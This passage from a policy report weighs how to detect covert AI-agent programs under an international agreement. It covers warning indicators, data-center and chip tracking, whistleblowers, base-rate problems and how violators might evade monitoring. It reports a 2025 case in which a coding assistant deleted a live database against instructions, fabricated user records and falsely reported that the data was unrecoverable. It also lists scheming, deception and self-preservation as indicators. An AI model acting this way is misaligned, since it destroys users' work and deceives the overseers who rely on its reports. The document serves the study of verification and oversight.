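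- Scheming: the system secretly pursues goals its operators did not intend while appearing to comply.
- Manipulation: it exploits vulnerable users or weak oversight.
- Deception: it creates false beliefs through misstatements or omissions.
- Self-preservation: it avoids shutdown, correction or replacement.
- Unauthorized resource acquisition: it obtains access, permissions or human help beyond its limits.
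- Goal misgeneralization: it learns the wrong goal in training and pursues it competently in a new situation.
- Model and behavior drift: its safe behavior weakens over repeated use and updates.

They combine the indicators with a scale of warning levels.

| Level | Name | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | No indications in research, testing or everyday use |
| 1 | Low | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
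| 2 | Medium | Several research findings on the same indicator, or isolated incidents in everyday use |
| 3 | High | Several everyday incidents with a consistent pattern, or two or more indicators in one system |
| 4 | Severe | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment, measurable harm |
| 5 | Emergency | Controls have failed, corrections do not work, and harm is occurring on a large scale |

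Tkeshelashvili and colleagues take no position on the current level, and one of their examples shows how hard it would be to agree on one. In 2025 an AI coding assistant deleted a live database despite repeated instructions to change nothing. It then created more than 4,000 fake user records and falsely reported that nobody could restore the data. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues connect this case with deception, self-preservation and scheming. The conditions under level 4 include concealment, measurable harm and three indicators in one case, but an isolated incident belongs to level 2. The definitions do not specify whether meeting one level 4 condition is enough.

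Some of the indications are only weak evidence of danger. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues count insecure code from AI assistants as goal misgeneralization and cite a study that found vulnerabilities in about 12 percent of AI-generated files. Human programmers write insecure code too, so the assistants may just be making ordinary mistakes.

### Watching organizations instead of AI systems

Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 specialists for *Signals in the Noise*, then listed 12 traces that outsiders could see if an AI system escaped control. They rated how feasible and valuable it would be to monitor each one. They gave the top rating on both counts to published transcripts in which users record manipulative or disobedient behavior by an AI system. They gave a low value rating to monitoring for activity at a pace no human could sustain, such as several days of continuous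 programming, because it is easy to imitate.

Both frameworks mainly cover the behavior of AI systems, but a list for covert programs has to cover the conduct of organizations. If an agent in a secret program obeyed its operators perfectly, it would match none of the seven indicators but still violate a tools-only rule. A permitted tool might deceive its users without breaking that rule. Outsiders also can't record a system's behavior without access to the system or its users, and a secret program would try to deny them both.

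Patton's first question, what an adversary must do to prepare, is therefore a better starting point. A covert agent program would have to take most of these steps:

1. Obtain chips, along with the power and buildings to run them.
2. Recruit people who know how to build agents.
3. Train, steal or download a base model, a general model that developers adapt through further training.
4. Create practice tasks and simulated environments for long, multi-step work.
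5. Test how well the agents work without help.
6. Provide enough computing capacity to run many agents.
7. Keep all of this secret.

The size of the first step depends heavily on the third, since a program that adapts an existing model needs no large training run.

### Chips, power and buildings

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimate that 100,000 H100 chips need about 130 megawatts of power. A cluster of 5,000 needs about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, examine how the outward signs of a data center change with its size, using a rounder figure of about 1 megawatt per 1,000 H100 equivalents.

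| H100 equivalents | Approximate power | Outward signs | Chance of finding it if nobody hides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100–130 megawatts | Very large cooling and power equipment | High |
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large chiller plants that are unusual for a building of about 2,000 square meters | Fairly high, mainly from satellites |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets | Much lower |
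| 100 | 0.1 megawatt | Ordinary air-conditioning units on a 12-meter container | Very low |

Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret sites of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100 equivalents if a state actively hides its facilities, though they think the larger sites would be hard to conceal.

The boundary at 10,000 rests on a single analysis, as its proponents acknowledge. A program that classified satellite images recognized every data center in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size. This result does not show how many ordinary buildings analysts would have to examine to find one secret site. Only 3 percent of American commercial buildings smaller than about 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, but the United States has almost 6 million commercial buildings. Most of these towers are smaller than a data center's, which would help analysts narrow the search,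 but many candidates would remain.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* is more pessimistic about finding unknown sites. It concludes that even the data centers it considers, those of at least 50 to 100 megawatts, may look too generic to identify unless their location is already known. This assessment comes from a trained image analyst and is probably the better guide to searching a whole country. Satellites are much more useful once another source suggests where to look.

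Satellite images are most useful during construction. In April 2025 the company building a data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, announced that the steel structures were complete. A satellite image from earlier that month showed that the foundations were unfinished, and the steel was only nearing completion in August. Images taken before the roof goes on may also show how many rows of computers the building will hold. Once a site is operating, parked cars may be the only visible sign of activity.

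Analysts can also estimate a known site's capacity. The research group Epoch AI counted the cooling equipment at Colossus, a Memphis data center that belongs to the AI company xAI, and estimated its power at 200 to 500 megawatts, compared with a published figure of 300. Such an estimate is accurate enough to distinguish a large project from a small one, but analysts can't use it to tell what the chips are doing.

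Electricity records have a similar limitation. A power company would notice a steady load of 10 megawatts, but Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above that size. Cryptocurrency mines, smelters and paper mills also draw large amounts of power day and night. A foreign intelligence service would also need access to the records, which a government hiding a program would be unlikely to provide.

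Scher and Thiergart therefore prefer to track chips. Fewer than 20 factories make the advanced chips that AI needs, and other kinds of computing used more than 80 percent of data center power in 2024. Inspectors who tracked chips would have fewer places to watch and would intrude less on unrelated work.

Existing chips are harder to track than new ones. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, about 1.1 million are in Chinese hands and the rest belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further research could trace many of these but would still leave on the order of a million unaccounted for, enough for about a hundred clusters of 10,000 chips. Knowing a chip's owner also does not reveal its location, and Epoch AI's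 catalog of large data centers covers only 15 percent of the chips.

Better methods make the search harder over time. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that AI developers need about a third as much compute each year to reach the same ability. At that rate, a model that required 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have needed only about 1,000 two years later. A project large enough for satellites to probably detect could therefore shrink within two years to a size they would probably miss. A successful ban on research into better methods would slow this change, but a covert program might continue the research.

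Such research needs little equipment. Scher cites a study of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that developers had used fewer than 8 H100 equivalents for about half of them. Scher knows of no way to find every cluster of that size. But ideas that work in small experiments often fail in large models, so a program would need larger tests to advance beyond existing systems, and those tests would be easier to detect.

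A program might also spread a large training run over many small sites. *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), a summary of work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a gap in a draft treaty by the institute's staff that would have let a violator link thousands of clusters, each just below the treaty's limit of 16 H100 equivalents. The institute added a limit on the chips' total memory. It estimates that this nearly doubles the cost of such a scheme and requires five times as many sites. The change would do little against a program that adapted an existing model.

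### Specialist staff

Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people are capable of advancing frontier AI. The broadest count, which includes all software engineers, is tens of millions. An intelligence service could follow the careers of several thousand leading researchers, but not those of every programmer.

*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) proposes that a government keep lists of the most important researchers and organizations in a rival country and combine them with power grid data and evidence of chip smuggling. One purpose is to avoid exaggerating the rival's progress, so a good list could help prevent false alarms as well as missed programs. Some Manhattan Project scientists later believed that mistaken estimates of German and Soviet nuclear work had made them less cautious than they should have been.

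Researchers may reveal a secret project by disappearing from public view. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped publishing papers on nuclear fission and suspected a secret bomb program. This sign would be weaker in AI, where companies already keep much of their research private and specialists often leave to start new businesses. It would be stronger if a whole group with complementary skills stopped publishing at about the same time.

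A legal ban might also make hiring easier to interpret. Scher speculates that criminal penalties would reduce work on frontier AI to between 1 and 10 percent of its previous level. If most lawful employers left the field, an organization still seeking experts in autonomous agents would stand out more.

Watching people will become less useful if AI systems take over the research. Scher expects that once AI systems can do most of the research, a covert project might need only compute. A few trusted engineers could then replace a large staff whose absence from public life someone might notice.

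### The steps specific to agents

Any large AI project would involve most of the preparations described so far, including a banned attempt to train a more capable tool. To distinguish an agent program from these other projects, analysts would need signs of what the model was learning to do and how its operators were using it.

Acquiring a base model would be weak evidence of a covert program, because a violator could download a publicly released one, as many people do for ordinary purposes. Stealing a private model would be more suspicious, but a criminal or a competitor might also do that.

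The program would probably train its model further on long tasks. Developers commonly use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens the choices that led to success. For office work, the model might practice in a copy of a company's email, files and accounting system. Its task might be to correct a month of invoices, with separate software to check the result. A developer would need many such practice environments to train a general agent, because a model that practiced only on invoices might learn little else.

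Building training environments for AI agents requires programmers, copies of commercial software and experts in the work being taught. A covert program might hire accountants, engineers and lawyers to write tasks and grade the results, or it might buy finished environments from a supplier. These purchases could have a lawful purpose, since a company might use the same material to test a permitted tool or train a narrow system. An order for tasks that last several days and cover many unrelated jobs would be harder to explain.

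Published lists of warning signs barely cover these environments. Scher mentions them once, as an example of valuable data that companies should protect from theft.

The program would also need to test how long its agents could work without help. Testers might give them increasingly long tasks, record where they failed, and pay people to do the same tasks for comparison. Almost all of this could happen on an isolated network. Even a leaked test report might be ambiguous, because regulators could require similar tests to confirm that a permitted tool could not work autonomously.

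Agents need AI chips, and each one usually also needs a computer where it can open files and run programs. Operators normally provide a virtual machine, which is a simulated computer on a shared server. An order for many ordinary servers alongside a cluster of AI chips could therefore suggest agents, but cloud companies and software testers use virtual machines for many other purposes.

The time of day when chips are busy might be another clue. People tend to use tools during their waking hours, whereas agents can work all night. But training also keeps chips busy at night, and Koopmanschap and Barten describe a flat electrical load as typical of data centers in general. Analysts would need records from inside the facility to tell these uses apart.

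The specialists Bollinger and colleagues interviewed had the most confidence in monitoring traffic to inference providers, the companies that run models for customers over the internet. An agent that relies on such a provider must contact it repeatedly. Only a few companies offer the most advanced models this way, so they could see a large share of the traffic. A state with its own chips and a copy of a model would not need these providers. Bollinger and colleagues accept that outsiders can see less as operators move from cloud services to their own machines.

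*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) recommends monitoring groups of agents for sudden jumps in collective problem-solving ability, especially if the group is also accumulating resources and coordinating more closely. Such a jump would be much closer to direct evidence of autonomous work than a building or a power line. But detecting it requires detailed records of how the agents interact, which the operator of a lawful agent market might have and a foreign intelligence service would not.

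### A worked list of 20 indicators

The two tables below assume a hidden state program with about 10,000 H100 equivalents, several hundred staff and a competent security service. Analysts have satellites, informants and the chip records that an agreement would create. Inspectors can enter declared sites but not the hidden one.

"Necessary" means that this particular program could not avoid the step. The last rating is the chance that analysts would notice the step within a year if the program took it. "Medium" means between one in five and one in two, and "low" means less than one in five. These are rough, untested judgments. Entries marked "derived" are inferred from how developers build and run AI systems, and those marked "adapted" apply a published idea to this case. A model's weights are the numbers that store what it has learned.

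Signs of any large AI project:

| Observation | Likely source | Necessary or optional | Main innocent explanation | Chance of detection | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. AI chips leave a factory or dealer but never reach a declared site. | Sales and customs records, informants | Optional, since the state may already have enough | Ordinary smuggling or poor records | Medium | Scher and colleagues |
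| 2. A country declares fewer chips than it is known to have bought. | Comparison of declarations with past sales | Necessary | Broken, scrapped or resold chips | Medium | Adapted from Koopmanschap and Barten |
| 3. A small building has cooling equipment suited to a much larger one. | Satellites | Optional | Ordinary data center or factory | Medium | Koopmanschap and Barten |
| 4. A site draws large, steady power for no declared purpose. | Electricity records, heat images | Necessary | Cryptocurrency mine or heavy industry | Low | Koopmanschap and Barten |
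| 5. Workers install substations, turbines or rows of generators at an unexplained site. | Satellites, aircraft | Optional | Industrial expansion | Low at this size | Adapted from the Federation of American Scientists |
| 6. Several leading researchers leave their jobs and stop publishing. | Publications, conference lists, colleagues | Optional | New business or lawful military work | Medium | Adapted from *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* |
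| 7. An obscure company hires AI specialists or rents many chips. | Bank records, job notices | Optional | Start-up that wants privacy | Medium | Adapted from Scher |
| 8. Someone copies a private model's weights without permission. | The developer's security records | Optional | Theft by a criminal or competitor | Low | Derived |
| 9. Many small sites exchange data in a pattern that suggests joint training. | Network records, inspections | Optional | Backups or scientific computing | Low | Adapted from MIRI |
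| 10. Training at a declared site uses a method that nobody has reported. | Review of training code | Optional | Independent discovery | Medium | Scher |
| 11. A model is more capable than its known compute and methods can explain. | Independent tests | Optional | Better use of an old model | Low | Scher |
| 12. A computing site has unusual guards, isolation or travel rules. | Informants, satellites, travel records | Necessary in some form | Military or commercial secrecy | Medium | Derived |

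Signs specific to agents:

| Observation | Likely source | Necessary or optional | Main innocent explanation | Chance of detection | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13. An organization buys or builds simulated workplaces for many unrelated jobs. | Suppliers, contracts, former staff | Optional but likely | Tests of permitted tools | Low | Derived |
| 14. It recruits people from many professions to write and grade tasks that last days. | Job notices, contractors | Optional | Tests of permitted tools | Medium | Derived |
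| 15. It trains general models on long sequences of actions. | Insiders, training code | Optional but likely | Training of a permitted narrow system | Low | Derived |
| 16. It measures how long models can work without help. | Insiders, test reports | Necessary | Safety tests of permitted tools | Low | Derived |
| 17. It sets up thousands of virtual machines for models to operate. | Server orders, insiders | Necessary for large-scale use | Software testing or cloud services | Low | Derived |
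| 18. Linked accounts work across many outside websites day and night. | Website operators | Optional | Ordinary automation or fraud | Low | Adapted from Bollinger and colleagues |
| 19. It sends heavy automated traffic to inference providers. | The providers' records | Optional | Business use of permitted tools | Medium | Adapted from Bollinger and colleagues |
| 20. It produces far more software or research than its staff could. | Publications, code, insiders | Optional | Contractors or skilled use of tools | Low | Derived |

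Eight of the 20 entries are specific to agents. Only two of these have a medium chance of detection, compared with seven of the other 12, and a state could avoid those two by using its own staff and chips. The two necessary steps in the agent group, testing autonomy and running many virtual machines, take place almost entirely inside the program's own network, so analysts would learn very little from finding no trace of them. The agent group also has less research behind it, since six of its eight entries are derived.

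The first group could therefore lead analysts to a suspicious site without revealing what was happening there. A hidden cluster might train a forbidden agent, design weapons or mine cryptocurrency. If an agreement required countries to declare all large clusters, a large hidden cluster would itself be a violation, and analysts could raise an alarm without establishing its purpose. Under a tools-only rule without such a requirement, they would need evidence from the second group.

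The ratings would change for the other kinds of violator. Entries 13 to 17 would be much easier to see at a known company whose code and records were open to inspectors. Entries 7, 18 and 19 would matter more for a small independent group, which might rent chips or use an inference provider.

The program's size matters as much as the type of violator. At 100,000 H100 equivalents, entries 3 and 5 would probably deserve a high rating, while at 1,000 both would be low. A state could also lower the ratings by making the physical signs smaller or giving them a lawful explanation. Both methods have drawbacks, because they may involve more sites, suppliers and people who know part of the secret.

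A confirmed entry should lead analysts to look for related ones, as Patton intended, and should not trigger a fixed response. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) gives similar advice about its table of indicators, which covers openly visible AI progress, such as the share of AI research that AI systems perform. It warns against treating the indicators as "trip wires" and says they are useful mainly because they give officials a common vocabulary and a regular way to reassess the situation.

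### Finding people who know

Because outsiders can see so little of an agent program, much of the best evidence would have to come from people inside it. Scher's catalog of 28 ways to verify limits on AI research supports this conclusion. Twelve of them apply to organizations that have declared themselves, five to declared chips and three to preventing the spread of dangerous models and knowledge. The other eight are for covert projects, and Scher lists them in rough order of priority:

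1. Whistleblowers could report through secure channels and receive rewards or asylum for their families. A comparable program at the US Securities and Exchange Commission pays 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010.
2. Intelligence agencies could monitor the communications, finances and contacts of known high-risk organizations and researchers.
3. They could also search for unknown projects, as they have searched for secret weapons programs.
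4. Inspectors could interview researchers and officials.
5. An international body could issue search warrants and inspect suspected sites.
6. National leaders could declare publicly that joining a covert project is a serious offense, even on a superior's orders.
7. Investigators could use polygraphs and any better lie detectors that become available.
8. Undercover officers could pose as recruiters or chip buyers to find people willing to take part.

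Most of these are sources of evidence and belong in the second column of the tables. A whistleblower's report, for instance, could confirm almost any of the 20 entries, but it is not a step that a covert program would take. The declaration by leaders would produce no evidence directly, though it might encourage an engineer to refuse an order or report it. Scher gives polygraphs a low priority because their reliability for screening is scientifically unproven, but thinks a doubtful result could still justify further investigation.

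In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe six largely independent ways to verify rules on large-scale AI. Three use security features in chips or devices attached to them, and many of these technologies do not exist yet. The other three are whistleblower programs, interviews and national intelligence, which governments could begin with relatively little preparation. They consider it unclear how well whistleblower programs would work, because that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

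The more people understand a project's purpose, the more likely it is that someone will report it. If each of them independently has a 0.5 percent chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance of at least one report that year is about 92 percent with 500 people and about 14 percent with 30. The real chances could be much lower, since a government can choose loyal staff, tell most of them very little and threaten those who talk.

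The same reasoning explains why MIRI is confident that a scattered training network could not stay secret. MIRI estimates that such a network would need tens of thousands of sites, each visited by technicians, so many people would know that something unusual was going on. This argument gives much less reassurance about an agent program that adapted an existing model, which might need only one site and a small staff.

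Analysts with a credible report would still need a way to inspect the suspected site. Scher points to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets a member state request a short-notice inspection of any facility in another member state, which cannot refuse. No state has ever used this power. An AI agreement could include a similar right, but governments would have to be willing to use it on evidence that might have an innocent explanation.

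## Which weaknesses of the method carry over to AI

Cold War warning analysts repeatedly faced the same difficulties. Most would also hamper a search for covert AI agent programs, though a few would matter less.

| Weakness | Cold War form | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidable steps | Attackers could skip or hide many listed steps, but they still had to move and supply their forces. | Fully for small programs, partly for large ones |
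| Lack of precedent | Compilers had only a few real wars to learn from. | Fully |
| Obsolescence | New weapons and procedures made entries outdated. | Fully for signs of size, partly for chip records |
| Low base rates | Most alarms were false because attacks were rare. | Fully |
| Fixed assumptions | Israeli analysts had all but ruled out war in 1973. | Fully |
| Self-confirming reports | KGB officers reported alarming signs because Moscow demanded them. | Partly |
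| Deception | Armies disguised their preparations as exercises. | Partly |
| Late decisions | Leaders could order an attack at the last moment. | Hardly at all |

### Steps that a violator can skip

An indicator is most useful when it tracks a step the adversary can't avoid. An army can't invade without moving troops and ammunition, and the constraint on a secret nuclear weapons program is even stricter. The National Academies, which advise the American government on science, explain that anyone assembling new weapons at a hidden site would need nuclear-explosive material. They would have to take it from an undeclared stock or produce it at an undeclared plant, so inspectors know what to look for.

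An AI agent has no comparable ingredient. A programmer can download a permitted model and turn it into an agent by adding software called a scaffold. A small group could do this without a training run, a large building or a recruitment campaign. The group would need a few chips and would have to test the agent and keep it secret, but outsiders could observe almost none of this.

The danger of such an agent depends on the model it uses. If the agreement allowed only weak models, an agent built from one would break the rule but might do little harm. A violator who wanted something much more capable would have to train or steal a better model, or run a great many copies of a permitted one. Training and large-scale use both require many chips, so the most dangerous violations would nearly always require them, though other violations might not. But if an agreement left today's models in use, as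 the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would, a permitted model might be capable of causing serious harm.

Inspectors could partly close this gap at declared data centers. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes equipment that would record what the chips compute and let inspectors check random samples. It could show whether a site ran only approved models and scaffolds. A violator at such a site could no longer secretly turn a permitted model into an agent by adding software. The equipment would not monitor undeclared chips.

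### No past cases to learn from

Compilers of Cold War lists learned most from real crises, which were rare. No covert agent program has been confirmed. The likelihood ratios are guesses, because nobody can count how many of the 20 indicators such a program would show or how often lawful organizations show the same ones.

Analysts have one substitute, which is evidence from companies that have built agents openly. Those companies' purchases, hiring and working methods show what a large project normally requires. Patton's colleagues similarly hoped to learn about Soviet missiles from American ones. A covert program would probably have the same kinds of technical needs as a lawful one but differ wherever secrecy mattered, and the list most needs to cover those differences.

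Even nuclear arms control, with decades of experience, has an incomplete record, because the public would not know about a nuclear program that a state had successfully hidden. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) reports that the international monitoring network for nuclear tests detected all six of North Korea's known tests. It finds no clear case of a state violating a test ban, although the evidence on the "Vela incident," a possible test in 1979, is mixed.

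There are reasons to think few such secrets exist. A weapon that nobody knows about deters nobody, and new leaders sometimes reveal what their predecessors hid. Of the ten states widely thought to have acquired nuclear weapons, only Israel and South Africa were slow to announce them. These reasons are weaker for AI agents, because a state could secretly use them for research or espionage and benefit for years. If no covert agent program ever came to light, that would therefore be less reassuring than if no secret nuclear weapons program did.

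Exercises could supply some of the missing experience. Daley cites a group of scientists who spent two decades developing and testing ideas later used in the verification system of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. He thinks AI would need much shorter cycles, perhaps beginning with separate national or unofficial trials. A government could have one team build a mock covert program and another try to find it. This would show which signs appear in practice, although the mock program's staff would have less reason to keep quiet than people who risked prison.

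### Signs that go out of date

Signs that depend on the size of a training run are reliable only if the relationship between computing and ability stays fairly stable, and more efficient training methods change that relationship every year. Koopmanschap and Barten compare four proposed agreements that would ban training runs above a fixed number of arithmetic operations, from 10²⁴ in the strictest to 10²⁷ in the two loosest. If the computing needed for a given ability keeps falling by about two-thirds a year, a model that requires 10²⁷ operations today will require only 10²⁴ in a little over six years. Even the strictest limit could then allow models with abilities that the loosest limits were meant to prevent.

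Developers can also make a model more capable without training it again. Reasoning models often solve harder problems when they compute for longer before answering. An operator can likewise let an agent compute for longer, or run several copies and choose the best result. Daley therefore calls training compute a workable warning indicator for the near term but not a measure of capability itself, and expects monitors will have to change what they watch. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* also predicts that checking only a model's total training compute, or the share of compute that goes to training, will not be enough.

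Computing at the time of use still leaves some evidence, because the chips draw power and someone has to own them. Analysts would lose the signs of a large training run, but they might detect a large operating cluster instead if the violator wanted to run many agents or run them for a long time.

Technical limits can become obsolete within a year. Before MIRI added its memory limit, its draft agreement relied on connection speed to cover scattered chips. The threshold was 25 gigabits per second, faster than almost any internet connection outside a data center. Developers considered ordinary connections impractically slow for training, but a review of newer methods showed that a violator might be able to train over them. The memory limit could need revision too, because MIRI tested it with a simulator that extrapolates from published experiments to sizes nobody has tried.

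Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcing an agreement into three tasks: controlling the chips at known sites, tracking new chips and finding hidden ones. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as the computing needed for a violation falls. Inspectors can follow each known chip individually, whatever the size of its cluster, so entries about missing or misreported chips should remain useful longer than entries about large buildings or large training runs. Even these entries will not remain useful forever, because fewer missing chips will be enough for a violation.

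### Rare violators among many lawful users

Suppose an agency watches 1,000 organizations, of which five have covert agent programs. Its methods flag 90 percent of violators and 5 percent of law-abiding organizations.

| | Violators | Law-abiding | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watched | 5 | 995 | 1,000 |
| Flagged | 4.5 | 49.75 | 54.25 |
| Not flagged | 0.5 | 945.25 | 945.75 |

On average the agency would flag about 54 organizations, and only about 8 percent of them would be violators. A flag is strong evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 18 (90 divided by 5), but the odds that an organization is a violator are only 1 to 199 before it is flagged. The 90 percent figure is generous, since outsiders would probably miss most of the steps specific to agents.

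Overall accuracy is a poor measure of such an agency. If it never flagged anyone, it would judge 99.5 percent of the organizations correctly but miss every violator. Grabo noticed the same problem in daily reports that the military situation was normal. These were usually correct even when analysts had little current information, because the situation was normal about 95 percent of the time.

Widespread lawful work that resembles agent work would cause more false alarms. A tools-only rule would still permit narrow systems that act on their own, such as software that runs all night scheduling deliveries. Companies would also test permitted tools on long tasks and run thousands of virtual machines for ordinary purposes. If these activities raised the false alarm rate from 5 to 20 percent, the agency would flag about 204 organizations, only 2 percent of them violators. If the false alarm rate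 stayed at 5 percent but the agency had to watch 10,000 organizations to cover the same five violators, fewer than 1 percent of its flags would be correct.

One remedy is to narrow the search before looking for suspicious behavior. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (Mulligan, 2026) gives the example of an intelligence officer who hides a memory card in a paper cup and drops it on the street for an agent to collect. Too many people drop paper cups for a security service to investigate them all, but it can investigate every cup dropped by someone it already suspects of spying. If chip records let the AI agency cut its list from 1,000 organizations to 100 without losing any of the five violators, about half of the organizations it flagged would be violators.

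A second check on the flagged organizations would also help. If it had the same error rates as the first and was independent of it, about 62 percent of the organizations that failed both checks would be violators. But independence is doubtful, because a company that runs a lawful delivery system at night may look suspicious both times for that reason. The second check should use a different kind of evidence, such as a software inspection if the first alarm was about power use.

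### The AI counterpart of the 1973 assumption

Israeli analysts thought Egypt would not attack without long-range bombers or missiles. A similar belief about AI would be that nobody can build dangerous agents without a very large computing cluster.

There are good reasons to believe that giant clusters are necessary. Scher cites research finding that the benefits of several of the most important improvements in AI methods depend on the scale of training, so a small laboratory might misjudge them. But a violator could avoid much of this difficulty by adapting a model that someone else had trained on a giant cluster, much as Sadat found a limited war plan that did not require the bombers. An analyst who was sure that giant clusters were necessary might dismiss a good report about a small site, just as Israeli analysts explained away the bridging equipment at the canal.

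An agency that narrows its search may also make a false assumption about which organizations can do advanced AI work. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* explains that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek is a subsidiary of High-Flyer, a hedge fund that used AI to trade. Trading firms often own data centers and use machine learning to develop investment strategies. An agency that watched only well-known technology companies would have missed High-Flyer.

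Analysts may also misjudge a rival's aims. In *Andrew Lohn Testimony*, Lohn (2026) told a congressional commission on China that American companies were racing to build the most capable AI at any cost, while China was trying to reach as many users as possible with cheap models that were good enough. If this is right, a secret Chinese program to build the most advanced agents is less likely. But like the belief about Egypt, this view of China's aims could be accurate when analysts adopt it and become wrong after a decision they do not see. Analysts should start with a lower estimate of the odds of such a program and revise it as new evidence appears.

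This weakness carries over fully because it comes from how people reason. But governments can test the belief about giant clusters more easily than Israel could test its theory of Sadat's thinking. Every year, they could ask a skilled team to build the most capable agent it can with a permitted model and a small number of chips. If the team did much better than expected, officials would have to reconsider which sites they treat as too small to matter.

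### Suspicion that feeds itself

The KGB asked its officers for signs of a Western attack, received them and became more alarmed. Rival governments could repeat this mistake with AI because some officials already assume that the other side is hiding something. According to The Washington Times (2025), Michael Kuiken, a member of the commission that Lohn later addressed, said of China, "I assume that their best is behind the curtain," and added that Americans should always assume this. Someone who follows this advice strictly can't learn anything from failing to find a hidden system, because the assumption already explains the failure.

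The same commission had publicly recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence. Chinese analysts could reasonably wonder whether part of such a program already existed in secret. If China then tightened security around its own laboratories, American analysts might count the added security as evidence of a covert program. Each government would be responding partly to the other's precautions.

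AI also makes it easier to invent intelligence reports. Mulligan, a former CIA officer, explains that informants can use language models to produce plausible stories from real names, organizational charts and their own earlier reports. Making convincing false photographs and documents usually used to require an intelligence agency's help, but now anyone can do it with widely available software. If an agency repeatedly asked its sources about secret data centers, dishonest ones would learn what to invent.

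An agency can limit this problem by how it rewards its sources. If whistleblowers receive a share of the penalties collected, as in the American securities program, a false report earns nothing unless it deceives the investigators. The KGB instead required reports on a fixed schedule, which rewarded volume.

The weakness carries over only partly, because outsiders can check many reports about AI. RYAN officers looked for signs of a decision that nobody had made, and no inspection could have proved that nobody had made it. A report that a building contains 10,000 AI chips is much easier to disprove, because inspectors can visit the building if the agreement gives them access, and satellites may show whether it has enough cooling. Reports without a location, such as a rumor that a ministry has "something much better" than its public models, would be almost as hard to disprove as RYAN's reports.

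### What violators learn from a published list

Grabo advised analysts to assume that an adversary would try to surprise them, and to expect deception wherever the adversary could not hide its activity completely. Cold War agencies kept their indicator lists secret for this reason. Most research on verifying AI agreements is public, partly because rival governments and independent experts would have to examine the methods before trusting them. A violator can read it too, avoid the steps that are easiest to avoid, and perhaps create misleading signs elsewhere.

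Publication does the least damage when a sign takes a lot of resources to hide. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) tests such a sign. When many chips train a model together, they repeat the same sequence of work, so their power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. A meter outside the chips can detect this rhythm even when the operator mixes training with declared inference (ordinary use of a finished model). The researchers then tried to defeat their own detector. After a day of monitoring, their best method of concealment still escaped detection in about one run in seven, but it needed 93 percent more computing to train an equally good model. Even a violator who understood the detector perfectly would therefore probably be caught.

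This result applies to declared data centers with a meter installed, and to training in which the chips work in step. The meter would not reveal a hidden site or an agent assembled from an existing model. A violator might also find a better way to hide than the researchers did.

Compilers could publish the entries that are hard to avoid even when violators know about them, and keep secret those that an informed violator could easily avoid. Daley makes a related proposal for testing. A panel that both sides trust would study the more sensitive ways of evading detection, then release its conclusions and the range of uncertainty but protect the details. The inspected governments might still object to secret entries, since they could not check whether those entries were fair.

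### Why a program can be easier to detect than an attack

In August 1968, analysts could see the Soviet forces around Czechoslovakia but could not observe a decision that Soviet leaders might not yet have made. A covert agent program poses much less of this problem because building the agents is itself the violation, so analysts have to find something that already exists rather than predict a decision. An inspection can also confirm a correct warning, whereas officials may argue for years about whether a warning of an attack that never came was a false alarm. Analysts would still have to determine what a site is used for.

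The supply of chips gives analysts an advantage that their Cold War predecessors lacked. The Soviet Union made its own ammunition, but advanced AI chips depend on a few companies. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the world's advanced processors, only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the fast memory that AI chips need, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could build a secret factory for leading AI chips today, and they expect this to remain true for some years. If governments directed every new chip to a monitored site, a covert program would have to rely on existing chips, which would wear out and fall behind newer ones. The main gap in this argument is that roughly one million existing chips may be impossible to trace.

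Large data centers are also harder to hide than troops, who can move by train at night. They take months to build and then stay in one place. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines an extreme case, hiding 100,000 H100 equivalents underwater. It finds this technically feasible but very demanding, mainly because large training runs now need extensive manual maintenance. Building such a site would also require a conspicuous operation at sea. No single detection method would rule out a hidden underwater site, but several together would make hiding one much harder. Sites disguised as ordinary industrial buildings would be easier to build and supply.

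Power use is a less certain obstacle to secrecy for a determined state. Scher and Thiergart note that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to a few hundred megawatts, so a government might be able to generate enough electricity in secret. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reports two further difficulties that Epoch AI has met even in the United States, where companies have less reason to hide. Data centers below 100 megawatts may not appear in any news report or database, and even a complete analysis of a known site may not reveal who uses it.

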